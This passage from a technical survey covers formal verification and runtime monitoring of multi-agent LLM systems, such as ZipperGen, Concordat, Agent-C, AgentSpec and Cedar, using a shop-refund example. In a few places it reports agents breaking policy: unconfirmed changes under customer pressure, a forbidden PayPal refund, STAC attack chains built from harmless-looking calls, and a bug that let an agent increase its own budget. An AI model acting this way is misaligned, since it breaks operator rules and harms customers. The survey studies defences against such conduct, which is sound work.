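These methods originally applied only to agents with ordinary programs. In separate work, Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio modelled fixed groups of agents that perceive with a neural network but choose actions with a program. Since reachability is undecidable for such systems, they considered only properties over a fixed number of steps. This makes the problem decidable, although it can still be very slow to solve.

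*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) combines the two lines of work. It replaces an unlimited number of agents with one "zero-one" agent, which records whether at least one agent is in each possible state, but not how many are. To verify that m chosen agents are safe for k steps in every run, the checker examines those m agents alone, and then together with the zero-one agent. The property holds for every group of at least m agents if and only if it passes both checks.

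The abstraction works because the agents in the model respond to which actions occurred, not to how many agents performed them. It therefore can't represent the shop's spending limit, because it would treat one payment of £100 the same as six payments of £100.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A network with two hidden layers of four ReLUs takes an agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers to guard. A volunteer can then guard or rest.

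They asked whether any two agents in the colony can both survive. In a colony of only two, both can survive two steps but not three. If agent A guards first, A has 1 point and B has 4. If B guards next, both have 2, and whichever guards on the third step dies. In a colony of three or more, any two agents can survive for the five steps tested, because another agent can take a turn guarding.

This result shows only that the agents can survive. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked whether the chosen agents survive in *every* run, and this property failed after a single step because all the volunteers might rest. Even with this tiny network, larger groups took much longer to verify. For two steps, the time rose from 0.09 seconds with two agents to 5.09 seconds with six, and the paper gives no times for six agents over four or five steps. One check of the stronger property took more than half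 an hour.

### Learned certificates for avoiding collisions

Groups of drones or robots can be much larger if developers exploit the physics of the task. A barrier certificate is a function h that gives every state a number. It proves that collisions never happen if it meets these conditions:

- h is at least 0 in every starting state.
- h is below 0 in every collision.
- As the agents move, dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive number α.

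The last condition lets h shrink towards 0 but never cross it. For a drone flying towards a wall, h could be its distance from the wall. The condition then requires the drone's speed to be at most α times that distance, so the drone must slow down as it approaches.

Researchers can train two neural networks together, one to represent h and one to control the agent. If each agent's certificate depends only on its surroundings, an agent with six neighbours faces much the same problem in a group of ten as in a group of a thousand. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained controllers with 8 agents and ran them in simulations with up to 1,024.

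This does not prove that 1,024 agents will avoid collisions, because training penalises violations of the conditions only in sampled states, and a violation elsewhere could still allow a collision. A verifier must confirm the conditions for every state before a learned certificate counts as a proof, so the limits on verifying neural networks apply again. The approach also depends on equations for how the agents move, and no such equations describe how an honest claim becomes a fraudulent one.

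### The gap between these methods and LLM agents

Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems for LLM agents verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. Their cost table attributes this range to a single study, so it is better evidence of what researchers have tried than of a fixed limit. Plans for realistic tasks can be much longer, and those for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, may contain hundreds of actions.

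The number of actions matters less than the number of distinct states they produce. An agent that edits a large program may create a new state with every edit, but a claim may have only four states (filed, approved, refused and paid), however many messages the agents exchange about it. This is why the ledger proof of R2 could cover runs of any length. Dantas and colleagues also describe AgentProof, a tool that checks workflows of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But developers have to define those workflows in advance, whereas most deployed agents decide what to do as they go.

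None of the 38 studies in the survey uses ATL or any other strategic logic. Two of them verify systems with several agents, but both reduce the system to a single automaton. One models robots that share factory tasks, and the other treats the language model as a component that can give any answer. A single automaton can show that an undeserved payment is possible, but not which agents could together cause it. The survey may have missed relevant work. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search, they found 11 suitable studies outside the 38, including one from June 2026 that translates ordinary language into strategic specifications.

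A shop could check R4 without verifying a language model, because ATL covers every possible strategy. The shop only has to list every action that the customer agent and the approver can take, and model the code that responds to those actions. If developers forget that the approver can also edit the ledger through a database tool, the check will not cover strategies that include such edits.

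## Message protocols that prevent deadlock

Developers can prove that a group of LLM agents will never deadlock, even without verifying the language models themselves. The proof covers only who sends a message to whom, in what order, and who decides what happens next. It holds for any answer a model returns, as long as the answer has the right type.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for this approach and a Python implementation called ZipperGen. Message sequence charts are an international standard for describing communication protocols. In a chart, each participant has a vertical line, and each message is an arrow from one line to another.

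### One workflow, one program per agent

In this language, the developer writes one global workflow instead of a separate program for each agent. A workflow combines messages, actions, choices and loops. An action can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The language describes each action only by the types of its inputs and outputs. For example, it specifies that `judge` takes a claim and returns yes or no, but not how `judge` decides. Every choice and loop has a named owner, the one agent that makes the decision.

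A procedure called projection then derives each agent's program from the workflow. A message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the recipient's. An action appears only in the program of the agent that performs it. At a choice, the owner picks a branch and sends a control message with the outcome to every other agent that takes part in either branch.

Suppose the shop wants a photo of the item for every approved claim over £100. The customer agent sends the photo to the payment agent, which must receive it before paying. The first column below is the workflow, and the others are the programs that projection derives from it.

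| Workflow | Customer agent | Approver | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer agent sends claim to approver | Send claim | Receive claim | – |
| Approver runs `judge` | – | Run `judge` | – |
| Choice: approved or refused? (owner: approver) | Wait for outcome | Decide, tell both others | Wait for outcome |
| If approved, choice: over £100? (owner: approver) | Wait for outcome | Decide, tell both others | Wait for outcome |
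| If over £100, customer agent sends photo to payment agent | Send photo | – | Receive photo |
| If approved, approver sends payment order | – | Send order | Receive order |
| If approved, payment agent pays | – | – | Pay |
| If approved, payment agent sends confirmation to customer agent | Receive confirmation | – | Send confirmation |
| If refused, approver sends refusal to customer agent | Receive refusal | Send refusal | – |

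The developer doesn't write the control messages. ZipperGen adds them with a reserved tag, so no agent can mistake one for an ordinary message.

Projection also preserves the sequence of dependent steps. The payment agent pays only after receiving an order, and the approver sends an order only after approving the claim. R1 therefore holds in every run, as long as the payment agent has no other way to send money.

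### When a message arrives early

Each pair of agents has its own message queue in each direction. Messages in one queue stay in order, but messages from different senders can arrive in any order.

Suppose the approver accepts a £300 claim and sends the payment order at once, but the customer agent needs a minute to produce the photo, so the order arrives first. Without control messages, the payment agent can't tell whether a photo is still coming. If it always waits for a photo before paying, it will wait forever on a £40 claim. If it pays as soon as an order arrives, it will pay the £300 claim without a photo.

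The control messages remove this uncertainty. They enter the same queue before the order, so the payment agent reads them first. They indicate that a photo is due, so the agent leaves the order in the queue and waits for the photo.

Bollig and colleagues describe a similar problem with four agents. A planner sends a plan to a reviewer and an executor, which work at the same time. An orchestrator needs the reviewer's critique before the executor's result. If the orchestrator processes whichever message comes first, and the executor's result arrives before the critique, it can reach a state from which no valid run can finish.

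Some control messages are unavoidable. Suppose one agent tosses a coin to decide whether to start another round, and a second agent has to take one step per round. The second agent can't see the coin, so it needs a signal after each toss. The same applies when the approver repeatedly decides whether to request another document.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let P be a workflow, and let D be the set of programs that projection derives from it. Bollig and colleagues prove two statements about complete runs:

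1. For every run of P, D has a run that is identical once the control messages are erased.
2. Every complete run of D, with its control messages erased, is a run of P.

Together, these results mean that the agents can do everything the workflow allows and nothing else. A further result shows that every partial run of D can be extended to a complete run, so the agents never reach a deadlock, a point from which they cannot finish.

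The proof is by induction on the structure of the workflow. The hard case is a workflow with two parts in sequence, because the agents may not all move from the first part to the second at the same time. The approver may already have sent the payment order while the customer agent is still looking for the photo. The zipper lemma shows that agents still in the first part can always finish it, whatever the others have already done in the second.

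Lean has checked the proofs, but they cover only the formal language. ZipperGen's Python code, which performs the projection and delivers the messages, must still be trusted.

The guarantee is that the agents *can* always finish, which is weaker than R3. If the approver's model call never returns, the other agents will wait for it indefinitely. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. They also assume that every loop ends, and they do not claim that the computer will give every agent a turn. Developers can limit a loop with a counter. In one of the paper's examples, two models compare medical diagnoses until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds, after which the workflow returns "unknown".

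The theorem also does not guarantee that messages are true or that the agents complete their task successfully. The approver can accept a forged receipt, and the customer agent can send a photo of someone else's kettle, because both messages have the right type.

Finally, the theorem assumes that every agent runs the program derived for it. A buyer's own agent might run something else and never send the photo, which would leave the payment agent waiting. The shop would need a deadline in its own code to close such claims.

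### Workflows written by a model

A model can also write the workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen checks the workflow's syntax and types, projects it if it passes, and otherwise returns the error so the model can try again. The theorem covers every well-typed workflow, including those a model writes. The model doesn't have to match each "send" with a "receive" itself, which would be hard to get right in every branch.

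Bollig and colleagues tested this by asking six models to split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. For x = 3, the instructions defined the whole answer as 0 to avoid dividing by zero. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run.

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Runs with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
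| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on its first attempt every time, but four of its answers were wrong. The incorrect workflows replaced only the division with 0, which gave −10. These are old models, and newer ones would probably write valid workflows more reliably. Some of those workflows could still be incorrect, because the validity check doesn't test whether a workflow does its intended task.

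That gap matters more when the workflow moves money. A workflow that pays a claim before asking the approver about it can be well typed, and the agents will run it without deadlocking. ZipperGen lets developers restrict which actions a generated workflow may use, but the shop would still need to check that the workflow satisfies R1 before running it.

### Session types and choreographies

Deriving local programs from a global description is older than LLM agents. Session types describe the order of messages in a conversation, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end". Multiparty session types start from one global protocol and derive a type for each participant. A program can then check each participant's code against its type.

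In standard versions, projection may be undefined because participants who don't make a choice must behave consistently in every branch unless they receive a message that tells them the outcome. The refund workflow breaks this rule without its control messages. The payment agent must wait for an order after an approval and do nothing after a refusal, but it can't tell which happened. A session-type tool would reject the protocol until the developer added a message such as "nothing to pay".

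ZipperGen avoids the rejection by always adding the missing information. This adds traffic because each choice can require a message to every other agent, and a loop can require one in every round. A developer working with session types may be able to design a protocol with fewer messages, but a model that writes workflows at run time is likely to benefit from a projection that always works.

Choreographic programming is closer still to ZipperGen, because it derives whole programs, not just types. In an example from *Mech* (2026), one process decides whether to pay, reimburse or skip, and sends the other a label naming its choice. Projection merges the second process's three possible behaviours into one program that waits for the label. The field's central theorem is that the derived programs correctly implement the choreography. *Choreographic Programming* (Acclavio, Manara and colleagues,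 2026) calls this theorem notoriously difficult to prove and describes existing proofs as complex, which makes machine-checked proofs especially useful.

### Enforcing a protocol by withholding tools

ZipperGen fixes when each model call happens. Concordat, a Python library, instead lets the model choose its next action but offers it only the tools that the protocol currently allows. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes an agent similar to the shop's payment agent. At first, this agent can only verify the buyer's identity. If that succeeds, it can propose a refund, which a person then approves or rejects. The model never has a tool for approving the refund.

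A Concordat protocol has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, some final states and a rule for which actions lead from one state to another. When a developer defines an agent, the library checks that every state is reachable and has a path to a final state. This rules out dead ends in the protocol, but the model could still keep talking to the customer and never take the next step.

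The library also checks agents that extend other agents. Suppose a developer creates a faster version of the refund agent with an `instant_refund` tool that leads straight to the "refunded" state. Concordat rejects the new version because the original agent can reach that state only through identity verification, a proposal and human approval.

Sikaroudi tested the approach on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. To pressure the agent, the customers first replied "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if asked again. The Claude Haiku 5.5 results combine three runs.

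| Model | Agent | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change | Task-runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The test's design guaranteed that Concordat would have zero violations, because the same keyword check unlocked the tools and counted violations. That check would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations are better evidence, since they show that a rule in a prompt can fail under mild pressure. Neither Haiku agent broke the rule when customers cooperated. τ-bench's scoring missed most of the violations in the first Haiku run, because the booking often ended up as the customer wanted.

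The differences in task success are not statistically significant. But in 11 of the 13 Haiku task-runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent ended by transferring an insistent customer to a person. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to explain that it needed a clear "yes" and to ask again. With gpt-4.1 and these instructions, Concordat transferred fewer customers than the standard agent did, though the change of model makes it hard to say how much the instructions helped.

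Concordat covers one agent's side of a conversation. Deriving several agents' protocols from a shared one is future work, so Concordat can't yet rule out a circular wait between the approver and the customer agent. Its code is also part of the trusted base. An early version accepted negative budgets, so an agent could increase its own spending allowance by handing work to another agent.

### Will the agents want to follow the protocol?

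A deadlock-free protocol is of little use if an agent would rather leave the conversation or lie. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) extends choreographies with what each agent can choose, what it values, and facts about the world that the agents don't control. Every protocol then corresponds to a game, which developers or the agents themselves can analyse.

In Pact's example, a bookseller knows a book's quality but a buyer sees only its price. An ordinary choreography fixes how the seller calculates the price and when the buyer accepts. Pact leaves both choices open, and a solver estimates what each side will do by simulating how each reasons about the other. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality and is more likely to accept it. A seller who anticipates this charges a high price regardless of quality. As the solver models more rounds of this reasoning, the buyer's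 decision depends less on the price.

This kind of analysis could help with random audits, which can make R4 true in ATL even though most fraud succeeds. Suppose audits catch one false claim in ten. A buyer who files a false claim gains £50 if it succeeds and is fined F if caught. The expected gain is 0.9 × £50 − 0.1 × F, so a buyer who cares only about money has no reason to file a false claim if F is above £450.

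The result is only as reliable as its assumptions about what agents value and believe. A buyer who underestimates the chance of an audit may file the false claim anyway. Gopinathan and colleagues call their work preliminary and have not yet formally defined Pact's semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct. Pact can therefore be used to explore incentives, but it does not yet provide guarantees.

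### Agents that share memory

Agents can also interfere with each other without exchanging messages. For example, two payment agents might both check the ledger before either records a payment. A deadlock-free protocol does not prevent this if the shop accidentally starts it twice for the same claim.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models each agent's work as reading shared data, generating an answer, and then writing the result. Database researchers have studied similar problems for decades, and Khan doesn't claim to have discovered new ones. The main difference is that a language model may take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, which gives other agents much longer to change the data.

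The paper defines four anomalies in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems:

- **Stale generation:** an agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that the shop removes before the agent acts.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's work stands even though it relied on another agent's work that the system later cancelled.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

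Stale generation is how the two payment agents break R2. Agent A reads that claim 7 is unpaid and starts generating its payment order. Agent B pays the claim and marks it as paid. Agent A then finishes and pays it again. Formally, there is a stale generation if

A's read < B's write < A's write

and the value A read differs from the value B wrote to the same entry. A model checker for TLA+ found a run of this kind with only two agents and one shared entry.

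Claim 7 was unpaid when A read it, so accurate reads aren't enough. The system also has to ensure that the entry stays unchanged until A writes. Locking does this by preventing B from using the entry while A is working. Serializable snapshot isolation lets both agents work, but when each one tries to save its result, the system checks whether anything that agent read has changed. If so, the system cancels the operation, and the agent has to start again.

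That check must come before any payment, because cancelling agent A's save does not bring back money it has already sent. Khan's model makes updates to shared memory atomic, meaning they all happen at once, but explicitly excludes outside effects such as emails and payments. To protect R2, the shop should let an agent send money only after it has marked the claim as paid. But if the agent crashes between those two steps, the claim will be marked as paid although the buyer has received nothing, so the shop also needs a way to resume interrupted payments without repeating them.

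### What Khan proved and tested

Khan used Verus, a tool that uses an SMT solver to check proofs about Rust programs. The development consists of 274 proof obligations. Some show that the anomaly detectors flag exactly the histories they should, except for the causal cascade detector, which uses a broader definition and can raise false alarms. Others show that particular systems prevent the anomalies.

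The three systems that Khan tested most fully are proved to prevent stale generation but not the other anomalies, which separate models and prototypes cover. The proof is conditional for one of the three, which uses a common form of snapshot isolation that skips the final check when an agent only reads data. The trusted base includes Verus, its solver, two assumptions about how the proofs represent names and empty values, and three unproved statements about Rust's locks.

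The main experiment used GPT-4o on three tasks, with 100 sessions for each combination of task and system. The table shows how many sessions contained a stale generation.

| System | Editing and reviewing a document | Planning, then carrying out the plan | Handling a support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Locking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot isolation without checks on read-only work | 0 | 0 | 3 |

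These rates are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. The first task requires both agents to read the document before either writes, so every unprotected session was bound to fail. The three remaining failures on support tickets occurred when an agent read an old version of the ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything, which skipped the final check.

In the document task, both protected systems also discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. The shop wants a second payment for the same claim to be discarded, but discarding a buyer's new evidence could leave a claim undecided. In a separate experiment in which agents repeated cancelled work, each cancellation required about one extra generation. Khan found that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on one task, while locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and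 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

How often stale generation occurs depends heavily on how agents share data. Khan converted 600 traces from the MAST collection, about half of those publicly available, into the required format and found no cases. Few of the systems that produced those traces let one agent change data that another had read and was about to act on. When three agents shared an editable workspace modelled on a published design pattern, the problem appeared in 90 of 100 sessions. A shop with a shared ledger is closer to the shared workspace.

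### Does it matter that language models are random?

The proofs hold even for language models that give different answers to the same input, as they often do. Khan describes the results as applying to deterministic generation, in which the same input always produces the same output, but the proofs never use this assumption. They concern what agents actually read and wrote, regardless of what else a model could have written.

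If an agent's model is deterministic, one can test whether a stale value changed the outcome by rerunning the agent with the current value and comparing the answers. If the model's output is random, the answers may differ by chance, and a single rerun isn't enough to estimate how likely the agent was to act differently.

Khan measured how often replacing the stale value changed an agent's decision. The decision changed in all 43 cases involving a reviewer, 18 of 33 involving an engineer, and none of 100 involving an editor that wrote a definition without relying on what it had read. Another language model judged most of these changes, though it agreed with a human on 59 of 60 sampled cases. Many detected anomalies are therefore harmless. For the payment agent, changing "unpaid" to "paid" should always change the decision, so the shop has good reason to block every case.

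### Do protocols give up too much flexibility?

People use language agents partly because these agents can handle situations nobody planned for. Suppose a buyer is halfway through claiming a refund for a kettle and mentions that it caught fire. A person would recognise a safety problem and alert someone. If the protocol allows only a photo, a payment or a refusal, the approving agent may understand the problem but have no way to report it.

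Protocols like ZipperGen's restrict who communicates and when, but not how a model reaches its decisions. They also don't need to prescribe a single sequence. *Strabo* (2026) describes protocols in which software tracks the available actions and lets an agent choose any of them. The buyer could then send a photo before or after a receipt. If two agents attempt conflicting actions, one attempt can fail, and the developer has to decide what that agent does next.

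Letting a model write the workflow allows more freedom, but it replaces the risk of deadlock with the risk of a bad workflow. The agents could also negotiate by proposing formal protocols to each other, analysing them and following the one they agree on. Gopinathan and colleagues want agents to use Pact this way, arguing that agreements in ordinary language are ambiguous, unenforceable and vulnerable to manipulation. They also claim that free conversation is fundamentally insufficient for robust coordination, but they don't test this. Three rounds of free messages ended Gemini's deadlocks in DPBench, although this doesn't guarantee that free messages will always prevent deadlock.

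The objection is strongest for open-ended work, such as research, where nobody knows in advance which agents will need to talk. It is much weaker for payments, because the shop doesn't want an agent to invent a new way to send money. A sensible design would let the agents discuss a claim freely, require a strict protocol for approving and paying it, and include a message that refers anything unexpected to a person. The approver could then report the kettle fire without gaining new authority to make payments.

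## Checking agents' actions against formal policies

A protocol specifies who may act next, but the shop also has rules about particular claims, amounts and accounts. Developers can write these as a policy, a formal set of rules for which actions an agent may take. They can check a workflow against the policy before any agent runs, or have a runtime monitor check each action just before it takes effect.

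### How R1 becomes an automaton

An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton for R1, which forbids paying a claim before the approver approves it, needs three states for each claim.

| Current state | If the approver approves | If the payment agent pays | If anything else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved | Violated | Unapproved |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
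| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Every claim starts as "unapproved". R1 permits the sequence *file, approve, pay* because filing leaves the claim "unapproved", approval moves it to "approved", and payment leaves it there. In *file, pay, approve*, the payment moves the claim to "violated", and the later approval can't undo this.

Before each payment, the monitor looks up which state the automaton would enter and blocks the payment if that state is "violated". Only logging payments would reveal the violation after the money had left. Each claim needs its own automaton, since otherwise approving claim 7 would also allow payment of claim 8. R3 is a liveness property, so this method can enforce it only once the shop sets a deadline.

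A solver can do the same job, and it is better at handling rules that compare values. Developers give it the events so far, the proposed action and the policy, and it checks whether any later events could complete the sequence in a way that satisfies the policy. Suppose the approver has approved claim 7 and the payment agent proposes to pay claim 8. The policy requires claim 8 to be approved before it is paid, but the events so far include no such approval, and a later one would not count. The solver finds a contradiction, so the monitor refuses the payment.

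### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many developers build agent systems as graphs. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the arrows show which step can come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, AgentProof, that checks such graphs before deployment. It extracts the graph from code written for any of four common frameworks, so developers don't have to build a model of the system by hand.

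The tool then explores the graph and the policy's automaton together, beginning at the first step with the automaton in its starting state. It follows every arrow and updates the automaton at each step. If the automaton reaches "violated", the path that led there is a counterexample. A 12-step workflow and a three-state automaton have at most 12 × 3 = 36 combinations. Another check removes every human step from the graph and tests whether a sensitive action, such as a payment, is still reachable. If it is, some path avoids human review.

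Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows with 5 to 12 steps each. AgentProof found structural defects, such as dead ends, in five of them, and ten had no human step. The researchers included defects deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are in practice. More usefully, AgentProof found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed.

The graph can show that every path to a payment passes through the approver, but not that the approver agreed to it. The tool also assumes that every branch can occur, which can produce false alarms, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, the tool recognises human steps by looking for "human" in their names, so it may mistake an automated step called "human_tone_rewrite" for a human one.

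A precise policy can also be the wrong one. One of the paper's sample policies requires an approval to eventually follow each software deployment. If the shop copied that pattern for refunds, the check would accept a refund paid before the approver approved it, which breaks R1.

### Stopping actions as they happen

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a way to check an agent's actions while it runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer (the trigger), if the recipient is not a verified family member (the condition), the agent must ask the user (the response). A rule can also make the agent stop, take a predefined action or have the model reconsider.

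Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot. When asked to pour water onto a laptop, the robot would plan to fill a mug, find the laptop and pour. A rule stops the last step unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the category of danger. With them, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger, so the result provides little evidence about dangers that nobody anticipated.

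They also report preventing over 90% of unsafe runs by an agent that writes and executes code. Their detailed results show that the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the fault it had been told to write. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

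The rules add only milliseconds to each check, but their conditions are ordinary code, with no proof that it is correct. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object that systems like AgentSpec can't express rules about the records that tools read and change, and they propose Agent-C as an alternative.

### Checking while the model writes

One test in Kamath and colleagues' paper closely resembles the refund system. A customer paid for an order by card and insists on a refund through PayPal. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to refund the PayPal account. Agent-C looked up the original payment method in the order records and blocked the refund. The agent then passed the case to a person.

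Agent-C uses a solver to check each tool call before it runs. If a call breaks the policy, Agent-C discards the tokens back to the start of the call and has the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the rejected choice. This requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. For models such as GPT-5, Agent-C instead prompts the model again from the beginning. After a limited number of failures, it makes no call and records an error. Agent-C also discards any call that the solver can't confirm is allowed, so a slow solver makes the agent complete fewer tasks but doesn't let violations through.

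Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C accepts keeps the sequence of calls compliant. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it". If the model ends a session with the file still open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover such endings. Agent-C could similarly report that a session ended without an answer to a claim, but it couldn't make the model answer.

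The proof also assumes that no other process changes the records. If the shop runs two payment agents, one could pay a claim after Agent-C has checked the ledger for the other. This is the stale generation that Khan studied. The proof also relies on some facts that come from the model. For rules that require a customer's consent, the agent calls a tool that records the consent. Agent-C can prove that the agent called this tool before acting, but not that the customer agreed.

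The table gives results for τ-bench's ordinary customer-service tasks. "Success" counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
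| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Overall, Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance average evidently includes 34 extra tasks in which customers try to get the agent to break the rules. The success average is harder to reconstruct, because weighting the table's results by the number of tasks gives a smaller rise, from 61.0% to 64.3%.

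The theorem predicts full conformance, so observing it mainly confirms that the software works. The success rates are more informative because they show that strict enforcement need not make an agent less useful. Enforcement did slow one model, Qwen3-32B, which took 44% longer on ordinary tasks than it did without any checks.

### Verifying the policy itself

A monitor enforces whatever its policy contains, including mistakes. Suppose the shop accepts returns for up to 30 days, but the policy's code tests for fewer than 30. The monitor will refuse every honest claim made on day 30.

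*VeriGuard* (2025) describes a way to catch such errors before the policy is used. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a policy function and a set of formal constraints, and a verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the constraints include "at most 30 days", the faulty code fails. But if the model misread the request when writing both the function and the constraints, the proof can succeed even though the policy is wrong. Once the policy is in use, the system can respond to a violation by ending the task, blocking the action or working out a new plan with the agent.

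Policies that depend on earlier actions are harder to get right, because a mistake may appear only after a particular sequence of actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy with seven invariants and proves in Lean that permitted action sequences of any length preserve them. The proof uses induction, like the ledger proof of R2, but it concerns the policy and not the agent's program. A language model writes the proof or looks for a counterexample. Lean checks every step of the proof, so the model's mistakes can't produce a false theorem.

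Software companies have similar tools. In *Securing the agentic era* (2026), Google announced a framework that uses the solver Z3 to prove properties of policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google intends it for AI-written policies, because an agent that adjusts a policy until it passes a given set of tests may produce one that fails badly on other inputs.

### Warning before a violation

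*ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates the risk that an agent will later break a rule. Before deployment, developers record the agent's runs and group its situations into a few states. ProbGuard then learns how often the agent moves from one state to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

Suppose the payment agent has sent a refund and is waiting for the bank to confirm it. In past runs, the confirmation came next 60% of the time, the agent asked the bank again 30% of the time, and it sent the money a second time in the other 10%. If p is the chance that the agent avoids a double payment, then

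p = 0.6 + 0.3p

because asking again returns the agent to the same state. So p is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. The model checker PRISM does this calculation for larger chains. If the result falls below a threshold the developers have chosen, ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

The model may ignore the warning, so the method can't guarantee anything about a particular payment. The estimates also come from runs recorded before deployment, and ProbGuard doesn't update them while the agent works. They could be badly wrong for a new kind of customer, or for a fraudster who deliberately behaves differently. The method could still be useful for risks that are hard to state as a strict rule, or alongside a monitor that blocks payments.

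### Proofs about permissions

Access policies are simpler, since they decide whether a given agent may take a given action on a given object. Cedar, AWS's open-source language for such policies, allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

*Cedar* (2024) describes how the designers limited the language so that a solver can analyse it exactly. The translation into logic is sound, complete and decidable, so in principle the solver always reaches a correct answer. A typical use is to check that rewriting a policy hasn't changed its meaning. Suppose the shop's old policy permits paying approved claims up to £500. A developer replaces it with two rules, one that permits paying any approved claim and one that forbids payments of £500 or more. The solver detects the change and returns an example, a request to pay an approved claim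 for exactly £500, which only the old policy permits.

Developers also need to handle errors carefully, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces one. Suppose the shop forbids payment if a claim's fraud score is above 80, and one claim has no score. The forbid rule produces an error, so Cedar ignores it, and a permit rule may let the payment through. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against the expected types of data, can help developers find such mistakes.

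AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced a commercial service that intercepts agents' requests to tools and checks each one against Cedar policies. The checks run outside the agent's code, so a confused or manipulated model can't switch them off by rewriting its instructions. According to AWS, the service also uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

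NVIDIA offers a similar arrangement for agents that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks the agent's network requests and can let it read from a service but not write to it. A separate policy prover uses formal logic to verify which permissions a policy grants. It can reveal that an agent with supposedly read-only access has another way to write.

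These proofs cover only the policy's text. Like other symbolic checks, the policy controls only the actions that pass through it and relies on facts from elsewhere, such as a claim's current status.

Actions that are each permitted can also be harmful in combination. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called STAC, in which attacks that combined harmless-looking calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. The study replayed recorded agent runs through formal monitors, using sources that include 36,700 runs from another benchmark and 483 of STAC's attack chains. It concludes that policies about an agent's history need reliable records of where data came from. For example, the shop might forbid refunds to account numbers that arrived in a customer's message. A monitor can't enforce this rule if the log shows the account number but not its source.

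### Shields for groups

The shields that Renkhoff and colleagues describe can also protect groups of agents that learn by trial and error. A central shield checks all the agents' positions and moves together and blocks any combination of moves that could lead to a collision. State explosion makes this shield hard to compute. On a map of 100 squares where each agent has five possible moves, two agents have 250,000 combinations of positions and moves, and three have 125 million. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), the researchers could not compute central shields for more than two agents on their grid maps.

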